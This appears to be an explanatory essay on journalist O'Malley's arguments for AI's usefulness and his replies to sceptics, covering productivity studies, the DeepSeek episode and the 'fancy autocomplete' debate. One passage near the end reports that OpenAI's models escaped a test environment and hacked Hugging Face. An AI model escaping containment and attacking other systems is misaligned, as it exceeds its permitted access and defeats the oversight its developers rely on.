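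*AI saves about 3% of your hours* (Sumi, 2026) describes a much larger Danish study, in which the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces to payroll records. Chatbots saved users about 2.8% of their hours, or roughly an hour a week, but had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were useful to most people. For that period, O'Malley was right that small savings were widespread.

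### Why a hobbyist can gain more than a firm

O'Malley chooses what to build, so he can pick jobs that AI does well and drop any that go badly, whereas an employee usually has to fix whatever is broken. He also starts most of his tools from scratch, and AI seems to help more with newer code. A study of one company by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

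He also builds these tools for himself, so he knows what they are for, can put up with an ugly screen, and can use them as soon as they work. No colleague has to review them, so he avoids the stage where firms lose much of their gain. But without that review, a mistake in a script that handles data could end up in one of his articles. Demirer and colleagues note that their data leave out software for internal use, so a private tool that saved him an hour every week wouldn't count as output in their study.

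Working much faster on one task can also save little time over a week. Suppose, using invented figures, that O'Malley spends two hours of a 40-hour week on code and AI makes him ten times faster. The coding would then take 12 minutes, saving him 4.5% of the week, which is not far from what the Danish workers reported. This calculation leaves out tools that he would never have built without AI, and since February 2026 those may matter more to him than the time he saves.

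Experience probably makes a difference, but the evidence is mixed. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), a study of 160,097 developers, estimated that AI had raised their quarterly output by 3.6%, and the benefits apparently went to senior programmers. But in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 573 consultants and found that ChatGPT helped them with data science tasks outside their skills. The consultants didn't reach the level of experts, and afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. O'Malley is somewhere between these groups, since he knows enough to direct the AI but couldn't write code professionally.

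A professional coder who commented on O'Malley's December 2025 post had found AI "of very limited use". Their work was extremely specialised, and the models rarely gave the right answer, though a wrong one sometimes prompted a better idea. Their employer restricted which tools staff could use, and the model they used, Claude Sonnet 4, was already several months old. They agreed with O'Malley about ffmpeg commands and had happily used AI for quick scripts in half-forgotten languages, but those scripts, which are much like O'Malley's, were "only a small part of my job".

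## How does he answer people who dismiss AI as hype?

O'Malley mostly argues with people who reject AI more firmly than the professional coder, who had at least tried it at work. They object to how it works, who sells it or what it reminds them of. His fullest replies are in two free pieces, the 2023 essay for TechFinitive and the December 2025 post prompted by Molly Jong-Fast.

### "It's just fancy autocomplete"

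In early 2023, commentators on O'Malley's Twitter feed kept calling ChatGPT "fancy autocomplete", and the phrase has lasted. In Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, Dan Kagan-Kans quotes the writer Cory Doctorow calling AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". The critics are right that an LLM works by repeatedly picking a likely next token. They conclude from this that it has no idea what its words refer to, so it can't be all that important.

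O'Malley accepted much of this criticism in 2023. He called the tools illusions of intelligence that didn't really understand requests. But he thought the illusion was good enough to transform people's work, and compared the critics to someone watching a magician and "being disappointed that he didn't actually chop his assistant in half".

This argument works as a defence of AI's usefulness. Someone who needs an Excel formula doesn't care whether the program that wrote it understands spreadsheets, provided the totals are right. Kagan-Kans also quotes The Nation, which likened AI's knowledge to a calculator's knowledge that 2 plus 3 is 5. Calculators are very useful, but The Nation was arguing that nobody can count on AI to learn and develop.

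The objection is harder to answer when it is about trust. A program that only imitates familiar answers might fail without warning on a slightly different sum, which someone who understands arithmetic could usually manage. O'Malley's magician example doesn't answer this worry. The Google team's test of easy questions produced inconsistent answers, which suggests that the worry is partly justified.

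However, models that predict tokens have turned out to be capable of extremely hard reasoning. In November 2026 O'Malley mentioned a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, as an example of what AI had just done. We can't infer much about a model's limits from the fact that it predicts tokens, so O'Malley probably conceded too much in 2023.

### "It's the next crypto"

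Many people first heard about ChatGPT just after the cryptocurrency bubble burst. Enthusiasts had spent years promising that "Web3" would rebuild the internet on blockchains, and some had then moved on to the metaverse. O'Malley thinks people who expected AI to fail too were making a mistake typical of AI itself, "faulty pattern recognition". Crypto had remained "the answer to a question that nobody asked", but people he knew were using ChatGPT at work within months of its launch.

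Molly White, a critic of both crypto and AI, provides the best support for this reply. In her 2024 essay *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, she says she had to guard against assuming AI was all hype because she had spent so long writing about crypto. She found AI more broadly useful than blockchains. Her proofreading prompt closely resembles O'Malley's. ChatGPT also wrote her a short script to convert a list of blogs from one file format to another, and it worked once she filled in her file's location.

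White still thinks both technologies do badly at much of what people try to do with them, fall far short of their creators' promises, and have "monstrous costs". O'Malley's reply doesn't address that comparison, because it only establishes that AI has real uses.

O'Malley accepts that AI's usefulness doesn't rule out a financial bubble. Investors lost fortunes on railways and the early web, though both were very useful.

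### Did DeepSeek prove the sceptics right?

The argument over whether AI was a bubble intensified in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a reasoning model that could compete with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. American companies had been saying that powerful AI required vast numbers of expensive chips, and investors suddenly wondered whether the money spent on them had been wasted.

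O'Malley thought that cheaper models were good news for AI. Bored Reading gives the subtitle of his post as "Am I mad... or is everyone else?" He made two main points:

- **Cheaper computing creates new uses.** As chips fell in price, manufacturers put them into things that had never needed them. O'Malley's lightbulbs contain semiconductors, and he occasionally has to update the software on his doorbell.
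- **Developers will use the savings to improve their models.** If a model needs less computing, its maker can train it harder or let it work for longer on each answer.

O'Malley accepted that the DeepSeek news was bad in the short term for shareholders in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. James Ball, writing in The New World, similarly called it "just bizarre" to think that DeepSeek had vindicated the sceptics, but thought their general suspicion reasonable after so many failed "next big things".

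In *Deep Impact*, Ed Zitron drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He admitted he had been wrong to assume nobody could make these models much cheaper. But he didn't believe price had been holding customers back, because companies could already test o1 cheaply and few had found a good use for it. He expected big technology companies to struggle to justify buying more chips. He also predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic's market for selling other companies access to their models would eventually collapse, and wrote that "Agents" weren't coming.

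Zitron was rejecting an idea called the Jevons paradox, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had cited that week. It holds that making a resource more efficient to use can increase total consumption of it. Whether total spending also rises depends on how strongly people respond to the lower price:

spending = price × amount used

The r1 model cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1. If everyone had switched to r1 and used ten times as many tokens, spending would have fallen by more than 60%. It would have risen only if use had grown more than 27-fold. O'Malley's claim that AI would become more widespread was therefore much safer than a claim that the companies would earn more from it.

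Events have supported O'Malley's view. AI use and spending kept growing through 2026, as did the market that Zitron expected to collapse, and useful agents arrived within about a year.

This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth, because the models also got much better. Zitron may have been right that few customers were waiting for a discount in January 2025, but he may have underestimated how many would want a more capable model. O'Malley's second point fits what happened particularly well, because developers and users have found plenty of uses for the extra capacity. A coding agent, for example, uses far more computing than a chatbot answering one question.

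Zitron had a stronger case when he argued that the American companies had no lasting advantage. O'Malley himself wrote, in the Persuasion article he quoted in December 2026, that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, was only narrowly behind ChatGPT and Claude on some benchmarks. He now remembers the DeepSeek episode as "a minor freakout".

### "It keeps getting things wrong"

O'Malley agrees that early versions of ChatGPT hallucinated too much. He suspects that many people who call AI unreliable formed their opinion then, or have only used instant models. He also thinks he gets better results because he asks suitable questions and knows when to distrust the answers.

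White's experience partly supports him. Her first tests went badly and she privately dismissed the technology, then changed her mind after spending more time with it. But she was writing before the first reasoning models came out, so practice must have mattered at least as much as the type of model.

The professional coder's experience supports O'Malley's case less well. When a commenter on O'Malley's post asked which model the coder had been using, the coder put their most recent question to the newer GPT-5 and got "essentially the same wrong answer". The coder's software didn't seem to offer a reasoning option, so O'Malley could still blame the model. But he could do this after almost any failure, because there is nearly always a newer or slower model to try. His explanation would be more convincing if he predicted, before anyone asked, which questions a good model would get right.

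It also puts a lot of responsibility on users. One reader expected Microsoft Copilot to become most people's main AI tool at work, but found that it answered very quickly and rarely switched to reasoning. An office worker who calls Copilot unreliable may be right. Another reader asked ChatGPT for restaurants on a recent trip, and most of its suggestions had closed. A reply suggested including "look it up" in the request so that the model searches the web. That tip is useful, but a traveller has no obvious way of knowing it beforehand.

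### "The people selling it are awful"

O'Malley answers people who distrust AI companies with his best-known comparison. In the post about Jong-Fast, he imagined that "some of the most annoying people on Earth" ran "Big Washing Machine" and had immense political influence. He argued that if one of their machines suddenly appeared in your house, it would still make your life better. He thinks AI is likewise useful, even if you distrust the companies that make it.

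O'Malley is right that disliking a manufacturer doesn't stop its product from working. Some prominent critics agree with him that AI can be useful. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Brian Merchant said he "would definitely not go so far" as to call AI useless and accepted that it can write code. He was more concerned about whether companies get their money's worth once somebody has checked that code for errors and security holes.

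White gives the strongest answer to the washing machine comparison, accepting that AI is useful but objecting to the harm it does to other people. She lists the electricity and water used by data centres, poorly paid workers who label data and sift through traumatic material, writers and artists whose work companies took without consent, lost jobs, and faked images. Most of a washing machine's drawbacks fall on the household that chose to buy it, but AI can harm people who have never used it, such as a freelance copywriter who loses work to ChatGPT.

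White also doubts whether some of the tasks AI does well are worth doing. If one person uses AI to write an email and the recipient uses AI to summarise it, perhaps neither of them needed the email. This is a good objection to some of O'Malley's examples of office work, but not to his use of AI for proofreading. White wonders whether she should pay a human proofreader, but admits she may never have intended to hire one. O'Malley's alternative to AI was to ask his partner to read several thousand words after a long day at work.

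The blogger Andy Masley says that when he calls chatbots obviously useful for some things, people wrongly take him to mean they are good overall. He thinks the world would be better without TikTok, but that it would be silly to call it useless to the people who enjoy it. He says much the same about alcohol and guns. He also considers it perfectly rational to believe that chatbots do more harm than good, for example because people rely on them too much and end up with more false information than before.

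A tool can help everyone who uses it and still leave them all worse off. Suppose that 1,000 people can each gain £10 by using a tool, but each person's use costs every member of the group 2p. Anyone deciding alone should use it, because they gain £10 and bear only 2p of the cost they cause. But if all 1,000 people use it, each gains £10 and loses £20. O'Malley's experience is evidence about the individual benefit, which is the £10 in this example. To find out whether AI is good overall, we would also need to know how much each person's use costs everyone, which White doesn't estimate.

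The benefits have grown since she wrote. In 2024 she thought AI could handle short functions but couldn't design a whole project, which coding agents now do routinely. Some of the harms, such as lost work, may well have grown too.

Another problem with the comparison is that OpenAI can alter, restrict or raise the price of ChatGPT at any time, while a washing machine does the same job for years, whoever made it. Users also depend on ChatGPT for information as well as labour. O'Malley ran into a similar problem with Meta's new smart glasses, which tempted him, but he complained that they would only let him use Meta's own AI model.

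In the same post, he concedes that the "Tech Bros" may be a malevolent force. Near the end, he suggests that Jong-Fast may have been weighing AI's harm to society against its direct usefulness. He then says that what she meant "doesn't really matter", because he was mostly using her post to introduce his own. If she did mean that AI's harms outweigh its benefits, a list of things he finds useful can't settle the disagreement.

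### Why does he think people are sceptical?

In his 2023 essay O'Malley played "amateur psychologist" and suggested four reasons for doubting AI:

1. The crypto bust had taught people to distrust big claims about technology.
2. Many of AI's loudest supporters were the same "tech bros" who had promoted crypto.
3. Doubt was professionally safer, because commentators risk mockery if they get excited about something that flops.
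4. People were afraid of what would happen if the claims were true.

O'Malley still believes that many people oppose AI simply because they dislike the people who favour it. When a reader suggested this in 2025, he agreed "100%" and compared such opponents to people who pretend Elon Musk's rockets are bad because Musk is a bad person.

These explanations are plausible, but a motive for believing something doesn't show that the belief is false. A commentator might criticise AI to impress colleagues and still be right about hallucinations. O'Malley's enthusiasm could be explained the same way. He sells subscriptions to a newsletter that advertises "mildly contrarian takes", and a journalist who praises AI while most of his peers complain about it stands out more than one who joins in.

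Whether it is professionally safe to doubt AI also depends on the profession, and for people who work at AI companies, doubt may be riskier than enthusiasm. A data scientist commented that colleagues in industry were much keener on AI than those in academia. Someone, apparently O'Malley, replied that he would "probably be an AI sceptic by the standards of Silicon Valley", because he thought AI was most likely as important as the internet rather than the wheel.

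O'Malley thinks fear is the most important reason for AI scepticism, because a world transformed by AI is almost too frightening to think about. He explains this with Pascal's Wager, an argument he thinks is also driven by fear. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to live as a religious believer, because a believer loses little if God doesn't exist, but an unbeliever risks an eternity of punishment if God does.

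The comparison fits poorly because Pascal's reasoning points the other way. It tells people to act as if the high-stakes possibility is true, even if they doubt it. Applied to AI, it would favour preparing for powerful systems whenever:

probability that AI becomes powerful × loss that preparation would prevent > cost of preparing

Suppose, with invented figures, that preparing for AI costs £1 billion and would prevent a £100 billion loss. Preparing would be worthwhile if the chance of that loss were above 1%, so even someone 95% sure that AI was hype ought to prepare. The attitude O'Malley describes is closer to denial, and he admitted that his own list of possible consequences tempted him to bury his head in the sand.

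He has since come to favour preparation himself. O'Malley (2026), in *The case for Nightingale Datacentres*, describes how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. He compares the incident to 9/11 as a warning and urges Britain to prepare for AI threats. Here fear has led him to take AI more seriously, but it can also lead people to dismiss AI, so it doesn't explain much about who becomes a sceptic.

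### Will there be a new digital divide?

O'Malley expects the gap between people who use AI and people who don't to become the next "digital divide". The term originally described the gap between computer users and people like his grandparents, who found computers completely alien. That gap hasn't closed. He cites estimates that around 1.5 million people in Britain have no smartphone, tablet or laptop, and that 7.9 million lack at least some basic digital skills, such as recognising a scam email.

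Some of the new gap seems to come from people not knowing what to do with AI. One reader who barely used LLMs had wondered what everyone else did with them, and planned to try some of O'Malley's ideas. Another pointed out that a beginner starts with a blank page and nothing to show what the program can do. If the first attempt fails, the beginner may reasonably conclude that the technology is bad.

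But the old divide was mainly about access and skills, and many people who avoid AI have both. One reader told O'Malley that using a chatbot caused them "cognitive and emotional pain". They disliked having to assess its answers, and enjoyed working out ideas alone or talking them over with friends and colleagues. They compared using AI to playing sport, where children who enjoy it practise more and so get better. In the same way, they suggested, people whom AI makes grumpy never become fluent enough to find it useful. The reader also had strong objections about copyright and the environment, but kept these separate from whether AI is useful.

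O'Malley apparently replied, "That's all fair!" But the objection is a bigger problem for him than his reply suggests, because the post also claims that it is "basically impossible" not to improve your life with these tools. A washing machine takes away only a chore, since hardly anyone misses scrubbing clothes by hand. For this reader, a chatbot replaces some of the work they like with checking, which they hate. They could learn to use it well and still prefer their life without it.

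People who prefer not to use AI may be at a disadvantage later if employers come to expect the speed it allows. The Danish study found little sign of this, but its surveys ended in 2024. The shift is probably further along in programming, judging by METR's trouble finding people willing to work without AI.

### The left and AI

In 2026 a similar argument broke out about the left. Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer that much of the intellectual left had settled on describing AI as autocomplete and so stopped asking what it could do. In *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology* from Tech Won't Save Us, Gita Jackson, co-founder of the website Aftermath, discussed why the left's hatred of AI is justified and why technology needs a different approach.

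O'Malley published a newsletter titled "The left needs to learn to love AI" in January 2025, the day after his DeepSeek post. His answer to the "fancy autocomplete" dismissal is close to Kagan-Kans's view of what AI can do. He needn't disagree with Jackson about the AI companies, since he accepts that their leaders may be malevolent. Kagan-Kans and Jackson could also both be right, because people can recognise that a technology is powerful and oppose it for that reason. Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, accepts that the left risks losing the political battle over AI, but thinks progressives could still set the terms of the debate if they "get our story straight".
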